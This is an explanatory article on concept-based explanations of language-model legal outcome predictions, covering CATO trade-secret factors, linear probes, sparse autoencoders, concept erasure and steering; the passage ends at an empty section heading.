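# Concept-Based Explanations of Language Model Predictions in Law

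## Predicting court decisions and explaining the predictions

Legal outcome prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from the facts of the case. A computer program receives a description of what happened, sometimes with the parties' claims, and returns one answer from a short fixed list. The answer may be "violation" or "no violation" for a complaint against a state at the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), or "plaintiff wins" or "plaintiff loses" for a civil claim. Computer scientists usually call the task legal judgment prediction, and much of their recent work on it uses language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text.

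Many people already predict court decisions by hand. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) lists plaintiffs deciding whether to file, defendants weighing settlement offers, insurers setting money aside and funders pricing claims. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) suggests that judges might also use predictions, to check their own rulings for consistency. Most of these users need more than a predicted outcome. Explanations are meant to show a lawyer whose client will probably lose which fact hurt the case, and to give a person who must contest a prediction specific reasons to challenge.

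### What the program reads

Most research uses published judgments, because courts release them in bulk. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) describes the typical Swiss decision as an introduction, a statement of facts, the court's legal considerations and the rulings, and uses only the facts as input. Court clerks estimated for the project that, outside criminal law, the facts take about 10% of drafting time and the considerations 85%, so a prediction that needs the considerations can be made only when most of the work is over. A model given the court's reasoning is also hardly predicting. *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tests models on American negligence appeals, where the possible outcomes are affirm, reverse or a mixture. It describes the task as closer to extracting the outcome than predicting it when the input includes the court's application of law to the facts.

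Even the facts section makes prediction easier than a live case file would, because a judge selected and worded those facts with the result in view. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much this helps. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. From a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, they predicted whether the outcome was a win, a loss or something else. Their best simple classifier, which weighs three-word phrases, scored 62.27 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that counts each outcome equally. A classifier trained only on 200 phrases they picked out because they seemed to give the result away, such as "respondents failed to", scored 56.07. Law PhD students given the same descriptions and summaries scored about 51.

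Giveaway phrases are therefore enough for a respectable score, but they are not necessary. After the team removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, the score was 61.62. That score deserves some caution. A language model compiled the list of phrases, and a law professor agreed with its sorting only 53% of the time on a sample of 30, so some leakage probably remained.

The other difficulty, besides wording, is that a live case has no settled facts. Liu and colleagues distinguish the evidence that the parties submit from the legal facts, which the judge finds, usually when the judgment is nearly ready. One of their 657 Chinese civil cases concerns a restaurant lease. The tenant's documents gave a move-out date of 31 May, the landlord's put it after 7 July, and the rent for June depended on which was right. The answer is in the judgment, but someone predicting from the case file has to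 guess it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, labelled 55.77% of claims correctly from the court's facts and 50.67% from the parties' evidence. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a gap of about the same size.

Lera and colleagues instead followed 102,721 American civil cases filing by filing, and at each point used what was then on the docket to forecast a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss or a settlement. A language model extracted information from the documents, and a separate statistical model made the forecasts. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, in a sample where plaintiffs lost 44% of cases, and right 95–97% of the time when they gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability. Intellectual-property disputes were among the hardest to predict. Scores from such different tasks are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a prediction about a pending dispute will often be wrong,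 which is a further reason to ask what it is based on.

### Two meanings of "concept"

Explanations in terms of concepts draw on two research traditions that use the same word for different things.

The legal tradition goes back to HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built in the 1980s to argue about American trade-secret law. Under that law, someone who has made reasonable efforts to keep valuable information secret has a claim against anyone who obtained it by improper means or used it in breach of confidence. HYPO describes each case by *dimensions*, which are legally relevant aspects of a case along which the facts can favour one side more or less. The leading example in *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) is disclosure. The more outsiders the plaintiff told, the weaker the plaintiff's position.

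HYPO used dimensions to argue in three steps. In a dispute over a power unit for automatic doors, the program first argued for the defendant by citing *Midland-Ross*, a precedent in which the plaintiff had disclosed its secret and lost. It then replied for the plaintiff that the *Midland-Ross* plaintiff had told 100 outsiders, far more than in the present dispute, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* had told 6,000 and still won. Finally, it responded for the defendant that the people told in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, while those in the present dispute had not.

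According to Bench-Capon's survey *HYPO's Legacy*, HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 cases. Its best-known successor is CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed with Ashley to teach law students how to distinguish one case from another. CATO replaced dimensions with 26 *factors* and covered 148 cases. A factor is a recurring fact pattern that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. HYPO placed a plaintiff's security precautions on an eight-point scale, whereas CATO has one factor for a plaintiff who took security measures and another, favouring the defendant, for a plaintiff who took none. Factors make cases much easier to compare, but Bench-Capon notes that the person who codes the case decides at what point on the scale the facts stop favouring one side and start favouring the other, so the lawyers can no longer argue about it.

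Factors also predict outcomes. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2015), in *Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, report the results of Issue-Based Prediction, a successor to CATO that groups factors under the legal issues they bear on. It correctly predicted the outcomes of 170 of 186 trade-secret cases (91.4%), but people had first read the cases and coded the factors. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) divides the reasoning that follows the finding of facts into three stages: assigning factors, resolving issues and determining the outcome. The 91.4% covers only the last two. A language model that starts from raw text has to handle all three, and readers cannot tell from its answer whether it assigned any factors.

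The other meaning of "concept" comes from machine learning. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 28 of them in one small open model. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and the model computes its prediction from the last layer's activations. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, but a weighted sum of many activations may be high whenever a text mentions, say, a confidentiality agreement. Researchers describe such a weighted sum as a direction in the space of activations. A concept in this sense is a nameable property that has a corresponding direction.

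The two kinds of concept may not match. Lawyers distinguish between information that a competitor could learn by reverse engineering a product and information that the defendant did learn that way, and CATO has a separate factor for each. Zhang and Ashley (2026) point out in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* that a model might connect a passage with reverse engineering because it detects this legal distinction, because the wording is familiar, or because of the commercial setting.

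### One dispute, four explanations

An invented case shows how explanations differ. Orrin, a small manufacturer, spent four years developing a process for curing boat paint and kept the process sheets in a locked room. Its competitor Teska wanted a licence and signed a nondisclosure agreement. Orrin then showed Teska the process, but the talks failed. Some months later, Teska released a paint identical to Orrin's, and Orrin sued. A language model given this account predicts "plaintiff wins" with a probability of 85%.

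In CATO's terms the dispute contains four factors:

| Factor | Favours | Fact in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in negotiations | Defendant | Orrin showed Teska the process during the licence talks |
| Agreed not to disclose | Plaintiff | Teska signed the nondisclosure agreement |
| Security measures | Plaintiff | Orrin kept the process sheets in a locked room |
| Identical products | Plaintiff | Teska's paint matches Orrin's |

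*Highlighted passages.* The system returns Orrin's account with two passages highlighted, "signed a nondisclosure agreement" and "a paint identical to Orrin's". This extracted rationale is meant to show which words in the input mattered most to the prediction. It doesn't explain why they mattered, and a reader who sees the agreement highlighted will tend to supply the legal reason herself.

For *written reasons*, the model adds a paragraph in its own words, saying that Orrin protected its process, Teska received it in confidence, and the identical paint indicates that Teska used it, so the court will probably find misappropriation. A rationale like this implies that the model reached its prediction through the stated reasoning, but the procedure often gives little reason to believe that. Several sample prompts in *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), a project on Indian courts, ask a model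 to give a 1 or a 0 for the outcome and *then* to explain the choice by pointing to key sentences. The model writes the explanation after the digit, so the explanation cannot have produced the prediction. Highlighted passages and written reasons are both post-hoc rationales here, because they justify a prediction without having constrained how the model made it.

*Concepts read from the activations.* A researcher takes the activations that the model computed while it processed the account and runs small classifiers on them, one for each factor. (The usual tools, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, are discussed with the first experiment.) The classifiers produce a list of scores: nondisclosure agreement 0.97, identical products 0.95, security measures 0.93, reverse-engineerable 0.04. These scores are evidence that the model contains information about the factors, but not that it uses this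 information to predict the verdict. To get a concept-based explanation, which identifies the concepts the prediction depends on and how much it depends on each, the researcher has to change the activations and check whether the 85% changes.

*A filled-in conceptual model.* Experts draw up a schema of the legal concepts, the values each can take and the rules that connect them, and the system fills it in for each case. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues turned CATO's factors into a program of this kind. Under its rules, the plaintiff wins the Orrin dispute. Orrin took security measures, so it made efforts to maintain secrecy. Nobody has contested that the information was valuable, so the program accepts this by default. The process is therefore a trade secret. The nondisclosure agreement creates a confidential relationship, and the identical products show that Teska used the information. Together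 these findings amount to misappropriation. Orrin's own disclosure in the negotiations does not change the result, because under the rule a signed agreement overrides such disclosures.

The program prints such a chain for real cases too. Given the seven factors of *Boeing v. Sierracin*, a 1987 American decision, it goes through 17 intermediate findings to reach "find for plaintiff", which is what the court held. The wording shows which findings rest on defaults. The claim that the prediction follows from these entries by these rules is the strongest of the four, and it is true only if the system computes its answer from the entries, as concept bottleneck models are built to do. If a language model instead predicts from the raw text and fills in the schema separately, the completed schema is another post-hoc rationale. Even when a system does compute from the entries, how it derives them from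 the text may remain as obscure as before.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two standards apply to all these explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a competent reader, here a lawyer who knows trade-secret law. Such a lawyer can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but judging faithfulness requires access to the model, or at least the ability to rerun it on altered inputs.

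Suppose that the account of the Orrin dispute came from the published judgment, which includes the sentence "Teska failed to produce any record of its own research", and that the model learned from thousands of judgments that parties who "failed to" do things usually lose. The written reasons are still about confidence and misappropriation, and any trade-secret lawyer would find them plausible, but they are unfaithful. When a researcher deletes every mention of the nondisclosure agreement, the prediction stays at 85%, but when she rewords the "failed to" sentence, it drops to 50%.

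An explanation that highlights only the words "failed to produce" is faithful if the system relied on them, but a lawyer would reject it because the phrase reflects how a judge writes up a losing party and gives no reason for the loss. In the employment-tribunal study, "claimant failed to" was among the phrases weighted strongly towards a loss. Watson and colleagues could read that weight directly because their classifier was simple. Such an explanation would be unwelcome in a brief, but it is very useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the system.

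Faithful explanations can also fail to convince because the system's legal rules are wrong. Suppose a competent chemist could have worked out the process by analysing a tin of Orrin's paint. In the first version of the program by Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues, that factor alone defeats the plaintiff. The printed chain would accurately report why Teska wins, but a lawyer would object that Teska had not analysed the paint, but had received the process under a promise of secrecy. American courts have agreed with the lawyer. In *Goldberg v. Medtronic* (1982), an appeals court held that a defendant could not escape its duty of confidence by pointing to lawful means of learning the secret that it had never used. The program got 25 of 32 real cases right, and five of its seven errors involved this factor. Its developers could find the fault because the chain was faithful.

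A plausible but unfaithful explanation seems the more worrying of the two failures in legal practice, because nothing prompts the reader to check it. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, warns that the fluency and surface plausibility of generated legal text discourage verification, and that less expert users notice fewer errors. Evaluations can also miss unfaithful explanations. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had law students and other language models grade a model's reasoning on 30 recent ECtHR cases. Such grades help assess the reasoning as legal writing, but a model could earn top marks even if its predictions did not depend on the reasoning it gave.

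### Is it there, is it used, does it help?

The experiments on concept-based explanation answer different questions, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

A researcher can test whether a model represents a concept by training a classifier to predict the concept from the model's activations, then checking it on texts it has not seen. If the classifier works for "agreed not to disclose", the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it to make its prediction. A similar classifier could probably detect that the Orrin dispute concerns paint, which would not show that the model bases its predictions on the product.

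*Does the prediction depend on it?* Here the researcher has to change something. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, define the impact of a concept *c* on an input *x* as the difference between two expected predictions:

I(c, x) = E[y | x, c = 0] − E[y | x, c unchanged]

The first term is the model's output *y* after the researcher sets the concept's direction to zero, and the second is the output without that change. If removing the agreement concept from the activations lowers the output for "plaintiff wins" from 0.85 to 0.60, the impact is −0.25. If the output stays at 0.85, the activations encoded the concept but it did not affect the prediction.

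Idle concepts, which track a model's predictions but barely affect them, are common enough to matter. Zhao and colleagues compare them to ice-cream sales, which rise with sunburn because hot weather increases both. In one of their tests, on a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a standard statistical method found a set of concepts from which they could reproduce 85% of the model's predictions. Removing those concepts one at a time changed the model's output by an average of only 0.001. For concepts found by their own method, which searches for those with high impact, the average change was 0.150. Their method had an advantage because it was designed to maximise this measure, but the 0.001 figure is enough to show that the predictions hardly depended on any one of the standard method's concepts. Film reviews are, however, far shorter and simpler than judgments.

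*Does knowing this help the user?* The answers to the other two questions don't settle this one. Suppose Teska's lawyer learns, correctly, that the prediction depends heavily on the nondisclosure agreement. She may already have known that from reading the file. Or she may notice that the agreement never specified what was confidential, which CATO counts as a factor for the defendant, and build her defence on that. A list of 400 weighted features would not help her, even if it were faithful. A legal duty to give reasons may require something different, because the person affected needs grounds that she can dispute. Testing whether an explanation helps means giving it to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing how well each group can tell when the prediction is wrong.

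## Locating trade-secret factors inside three open models

To test whether a prediction depends on a legal concept, researchers first need a way to find that concept in the model's activations. In October 2026, Zhang and Ashley tried to do this for all 26 CATO factors in three small language models: Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and Google's Gemma-2 2B ("B" stands for billion parameters). All three are open models, so anyone can download them, run them and inspect their activations. Zhang and Ashley wanted to know whether a simple classifier could detect each factor from the activations, and whether it could do so from only a few nameable components. The models only processed short passages of text and did not predict who would win.

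### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is the simpler of the two tools. To build one for the factor "agreed not to disclose", a researcher runs many passages through the model, some describing such an agreement and some not, and saves the activations at one layer. Zhang and Ashley averaged the activations over all tokens except the first, so that each passage became a single list of numbers, *a*. The probe then computes a score:

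s = w · a + b

Here *w* contains one weight for each activation and *b* is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^−s) turns the score *s* into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until passages with the agreement score high and the others score low, but leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on passages not used in training.

Such a probe has thousands of weights, none of which means anything alone. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to break activations into more meaningful parts. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, gives the intuition that although a large collection of texts may cover a huge number of concepts, any one sentence usually involves few.

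An SAE learns from a model's activations without any labels. For the activations *x* of one token, it first computes how strongly each of its features is present:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions *dᵢ*, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training pushes the rebuilt version x̂ towards the original while keeping most strengths at zero. In the version described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), it does this by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

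‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. The SAEs that Zhang and Ashley used for the Qwen models instead keep the 100 strongest features for each token, out of 32,768 for the smaller model and 65,536 for the larger.

The features are unlabeled, so Zhang and Ashley ranked them by how well each one separated passages with a given factor from passages without it. They then trained a new small classifier on only the best one or the best five. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the best single feature for information that could be reverse-engineered is number 790 at layer 9. Feature numbers are specific to each SAE, so feature 790 in another model or at another layer is unrelated.

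### The passages

Real judgments usually contain several factors at once, which makes it hard to tell what a classifier has detected. Zhang and Ashley avoided this by having a language model, Tencent's Hy3, write passages of two to four sentences, each built around one factor. A second model checked every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers kept a passage only if these checks confirmed its intended factor and any other factor followed logically from that one. This left 6,992 passages containing a factor, with at least 217 for each factor, and 901 containing none. They used about half of the passages for training and half for testing.

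They also had 220 passages checked by hand, with the models' labels hidden. The human judgment matched the label in 217 (98.6%). This is good evidence that the labels are right, but it does not show whether the passages resemble the facts of real disputes.

How hard the task is depends on the negatives, the passages that a classifier must learn to score low. Detecting a nondisclosure agreement would be trivial if every other passage were about an ordinary business deal. Zhang and Ashley used the factor-free passages and passages about other factors as negatives, so a probe for security measures had to rank a passage about a locked room above one about a bribed employee or a public disclosure. They left out passages whose own factor implies the one being tested. For example, a passage saying that the defendant reverse-engineered a product also shows that the product could be reverse-engineered,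 so it would be wrong to use it as a negative for the second factor.

### How well the classifiers did

Zhang and Ashley report their results as AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen passage containing the factor a higher score than a randomly chosen passage without it (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*). Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

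Probes on the full activations were almost perfect. For every factor in every model, the best of the three layers tested gave an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000. The SAE features came surprisingly close. The table gives averages over the 26 factors at the middle of the three layers tested in each model.

| Model | Features in the SAE | Five random features | One selected feature | Five selected features |
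|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32,768 | 0.551 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 0.534 | 0.954 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 16,384 | 0.578 | 0.950 | 0.986 |

The random features are a weak baseline because the draw included features that were never active on these passages, so comparing one feature with five is more informative. A single feature detects deception with an AUC of at least 0.999 in all three models. The defendant's use of restricted materials is much harder to detect. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature reaches only 0.861, but five features at the same layer reach 0.970. Some legal factors seem to correspond closely to one SAE feature, and others seem to be spread over several.

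A classifier with an AUC of 0.95 can also produce many false alarms. For a typical factor, the test half has about 135 passages that contain it and roughly 3,800 that don't. At one plausible cut-off, the classifier might catch 88% of the passages with the factor and wrongly flag 12% of the rest. It would then flag about 119 passages correctly and 456 incorrectly, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that results at fixed cut-offs should accompany the AUC figures.

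### One feature for two kinds of reverse engineering

Lawyers will probably be most interested in a result from Qwen3-1.7B, where feature 20148 at layer 7 is the best single feature for both "could be reverse-engineered" and "was reverse-engineered". It scores 0.958 on the first factor and 0.951 on the second. The other two models have separate features for the two factors.

The overlap makes some legal sense. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) lists CATO's rationale for each factor, and the rationale for these two is practically the same, that the plaintiff's property interest lasts only for a limited time. But the difference between the factors can decide a case, as *Goldberg v. Medtronic* shows.

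Suppose a vendor offers Orrin's lawyer in the boat-paint dispute a tool that uses feature 20148 as its indicator of reverse engineering. She now has a specific reason to doubt that indicator. She can test it by giving the tool two versions of the facts, one in which Teska could have analysed the paint and one in which it did, and seeing whether the indicator changes. She could not have worked out this test from a general warning that language models make mistakes.

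The model's activations contain something that separates passages about actual reverse engineering from passages about possible reverse engineering, although the single shared feature misses it. Passages about possible reverse engineering make up only about 3.5% of the negatives for actual reverse engineering, so a feature that scored the two kinds exactly alike would lose less than 0.02 of AUC. The shared feature's AUC figures therefore hardly bear on whether the model distinguishes them. The full-activation probe's score is informative, because a probe that could not distinguish them would score about 0.98, and this one scored at least 0.998. The probe may be detecting the legal distinction or a difference in wording.

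### Legal factors or familiar words

Wording alone predicts the factors well, which is a serious problem for the whole experiment. Zhang and Ashley also trained a TF-IDF classifier that never saw the models' activations. TF-IDF represents a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words, and gives more weight to the rarer ones. This classifier too achieved a nearly perfect AUC. Zhang and Ashley accept that their probes show factor information is readable from the activations but do not separate it from the words that express it.

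*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats classifiers working from the text alone. By that strict rule, the near-perfect probes give almost no evidence that the models have gone beyond the vocabulary of the passages. The result can vary by concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares probes with text-only classifiers on several concepts and finds that word patterns alone reach an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic language and for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The activations add about 13 points when the task is to tell whether a text is positive or negative in tone.

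Zhang and Ashley's examples suggest why words alone were enough to classify the passages. The paper prints four passages about a plaintiff who took no security measures, to show how the industry, type of information and style vary. Three of the four mention a "shared drive with no access controls". A classifier that learned only this phrase would do well on passages like these but badly on a judgment about an unlocked filing cabinet.

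When one model writes all the examples, a probe can also learn that model's writing habits. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, saw signs of this in a spam-detection task. They started with between one and ten real spam messages and had a language model write more. Doubling the number of examples helped their best probes, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made performance worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated messages. Every passage in the trade-secret corpus is synthetic, including the negatives, so a general machine-written style cannot explain the scores, although phrases that Hy3 tends to use for a particular factor could.

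Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, describe an extreme version of the problem. Their probe distinguished three types of reasoning in a model's activations with 100% accuracy. But each type came from its own set of questions, and a probe trained to recognise the question set did equally well. When they removed everything in the activations that could be predicted from the question set, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. This does not establish their conclusion that the probe had detected only format, because reasoning type and question set coincided exactly, so removing one was bound to remove the other. The experiment does show that even perfect accuracy is not enough to determine which of the two a probe has detected.

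A better test uses requests whose wording is misleading. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a user's request requires outside information, further processing such as a calculation, or a change to an external system. They then wrote 220 misleading requests. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which sounds like a query to a live inventory, although the request itself gives the number. The probes got all three properties right for 58–62% of these requests, compared with 36–39% for classifiers that saw only the text. On ordinary requests, the probes had scored above 92%. The activations therefore contained information beyond surface wording, but the probes also relied quite heavily on the wording.

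The trade-secret study has no test of this kind yet, but Zhang and Ashley propose one using passages in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures. For example, a passage in which Teska kept its papers in a locked room would share most of its words with Orrin's account, but the factor would be absent. Low probe scores on such passages would be much stronger evidence of a legal concept than anything in the current results. Good performance on real judgments would also be much stronger evidence, because the facts relevant to one factor may be pages apart and the parties may dispute them.

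### From detecting a factor to using it

Even a probe that passed these tests would not show that the model uses the factor. Zhang and Ashley did not suppress or amplify any feature, and they had no outcome predictions to test for dependence on the factors.

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (June 2026), Onami, Ma and colleagues intervened on neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up a model's internal computations. They tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions about Chinese, American and Swiss law, as well as tests in other fields. To estimate roughly how much the answer depends on each neuron, they multiplied the neuron's activation by the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with that activation. They then set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the Chinese questions fell from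 64.5% to 0%, compared with 59.9% when they suppressed the same number of random neurons.

This is evidence that those neurons matter for answering the questions, but only weak evidence that they have anything to do with law. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would score well above zero, so a score of 0% suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. In both Qwen models, suppressing the neurons chosen for one task also ruined performance on nearly all the others, including mathematics and translation. When the team excluded the neurons common to all seven tasks, the damage was largely confined to the task they had chosen the neurons for. In three models, they found what they call a weak tendency for scores on the legal tests to fall together. Some scores are also unstable. Qwen3-8B answered 14.2% of the Swiss questions correctly when intact and 43.6% with random neurons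 switched off, which is hard to explain as a change in legal ability.

A concept that is easy to read off may also have little influence on what a model writes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each on how well short descriptions predicted when its features would be active, and on how well amplifying those features steered the model's output towards the intended concept. The two rankings agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a correlation of about 0.30, where 1 is complete agreement. Among the features that steered best, the relationship disappeared. Writing about a concept on demand is different from relying on it in a prediction, but the result is a reason not to assume that a readable feature is influential.

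Even when a model is given the right factors, it can still misjudge which of them matter. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models pairs of cases already coded as CATO factors, so the models did not have to find the factors in a text. Every model could list the differences that might make the precedent a poor analogy. The models then had to pick out the significant differences, meaning those that one side could emphasise and the other could not explain away. The best model gave exactly the right list for 34% of the 253 pairs. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

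### What an SAE adds to a probe

An SAE may be unnecessary for a factor that a lawyer can already define. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE-based probes with ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods applied to the full activations, then chose again with SAE-based probes included. The second time, they chose an SAE-based probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no overall advantage when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled.

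Their most relevant finding for law is that the SAE-based probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Moving from four-sentence synthetic passages to published judgments would be a similar change, and probably a larger one. The ordinary probe also did better in Zhang and Ashley's own results, where no selection of one or five features matched the full activations on average.

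Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* after surveying 138 studies. They advise starting with an ordinary probe when the target is known. They consider SAEs more attractive for discovery, because one set of features can serve many questions. In legal outcome prediction, an SAE might reveal a feature that responds to phrases like "failed to", which no expert would have listed as a legal factor. Another modest advantage of the five-feature classifiers is that a lawyer can see how much each feature contributed to a score and compare those contributions across passages.

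All of these methods require access to the activations. A lawyer who uses a closed model through a website or a paid service receives only its output, so neither she nor an independent expert can run a probe on it, though the developer can. Anthropic, for example, trained the SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on its own closed model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A person contesting a prediction from such a system would have to rely on the developer's account of the model's internal concepts, or persuade a court or regulator to order access. Results from a small open model cannot replace that access, because even the three models in Zhang and Ashley's study differ in which factors share a feature.

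## Removing legal concepts from a model that predicts human rights judgments

Zhang and Ashley left it to future work to test whether changing a model's activations changes its output. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, had already tried this in another area of law. They removed legal concepts from the activations of a model that predicts ECtHR judgments and found that it predicted about as well without them. They concluded that such predictions are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. They may be right, but the experiment is much weaker evidence for this than it first appears.

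### Sensitivity, erasure and steering

Suppose a layer produces only two activations, h = (2, 1), for a complaint about a slow trial, and the first activation tracks the concept "unreasonable delay". The concept's direction is then v = (1, 0). The model's output for "violation" is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h.

If w = (0, 1.5), the output is 1.5. Erasing the concept sets the first activation to zero, leaving (0, 1), and the output is still 1.5. A probe could read the delay from the original activations, but the prediction doesn't use it. If w = (0.5, 1), the output is 2 before erasure and 1 afterwards, so half of the original output depended on the delay.

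A researcher can also measure the dependence without removing anything. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed for image classifiers, starts from a set of examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. A linear probe learns to tell the two sets apart, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept direction *v*. The next step is to calculate how fast the output rises when the activations of a given input move slightly along *v*:

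S = ∇output · v

In the two-number example, S is w · v, which is 0 for the first set of weights and 0.5 for the second. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras would mean that a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra output for 90% of zebra pictures. Because the score depends only on the sign of S, it would still be 0.9 if all those rises were tiny.

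Even a random set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the direction, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test helps filter out meaningless directions, but a direction that passes can still represent something other than the concept it is named after. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because many of the example photographs showed suits. Similarly, a direction for "unreasonable delay" could represent the long lists of dates that slow trials produce.

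*Steering* adds the concept instead of removing it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which α sets the strength of the push:

h′ = h + αv

The table applies all three tests to the example, with α = 2.

| Output weights | Original output | Sensitivity | Output after erasure | Output after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

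The tests agree here because the output is a plain weighted sum. When more layers follow, the tests can disagree, since a small push, a complete removal and a large addition may affect those layers differently. Steering shows that the model responds to a concept when someone adds it, but this doesn't prove that the concept affected the original prediction.

Steering is still a useful check on probes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that detecting a concept with a probe and then steering with it is a stronger test than detecting it alone. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical language models, found no relationship between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on that case (correlation −0.002).

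### How erasure works in a real model

After a researcher removes one direction from a real model's activations, a new classifier can often find the concept along another. One solution is to train a classifier, remove its direction and repeat until nothing is left to find. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, show that this can remove more directions than necessary. They treat erasure as a game between a linear classifier with weights θ, which tries to detect the concept, and a projection *P*, which removes a fixed number of directions to make detection as hard as possible:

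min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ)

Here *xₙ* is the activations for text *n*, and *yₙ* indicates whether the concept is present. If *P* succeeds, even the best linear classifier does little better than guessing, and the rest of the activations change as little as possible. A nonlinear classifier might still recover the concept.

Erasure can leave some of the concept behind, or it can damage other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls these failures of completeness and selectivity, respectively. The medical study had the second problem. Erasing one concept lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, apparently because 88% of the signal behind that concept overlapped with what the model needed for its ordinary task. A drop in performance after erasure therefore doesn't always mean that the model was using the concept.

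The opposite mistake is also possible. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective and leaves the predictions unchanged, so a researcher who sees no change after an erasure must first check that the concept was there to erase.

### Searching for concepts that matter

TCAV, erasure and steering all test concepts that someone has chosen in advance. HI-Concept, the method with which Zhao and colleagues found their high-impact concepts, instead searches for directions whose removal changes the output. It trains a small network that scores how strongly each of, say, 10 concepts is present in a text's activations and then rebuilds the activations from those scores. Training pushes the network to rebuild the activations accurately, preserve the model's predictions and keep the concepts distinct. It also includes a "causality loss":

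L = −Σ |output without concept cᵢ − output with concept cᵢ|

Because of the minus sign, minimising this loss makes the changes larger. Zhao and colleagues tested it on BERT, a 2018 Google language model they had trained to sort news articles by topic. Adding the causality loss doubled the average impact of a concept from 0.029 to 0.058, and the rebuilt activations still gave the model's original prediction 99.9% of the time.

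These figures measure the effect of removing a concept from the rebuilt activations. The small network may have learned a reconstruction that depends heavily on each concept, even if the original model spreads the same information more widely. Getting the same predictions from the original and rebuilt activations does not rule this out.

The concepts also have no names. One concept from the news articles appears as a list of keywords including "football", "Yankees", "NFL" and "coach", which is easy to interpret. Zhao and colleagues did not test legal texts, where a list such as "hearing", "adjourned" and "pending" might stand for unreasonable delay or just for procedural vocabulary.

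### A model with three possible outcomes

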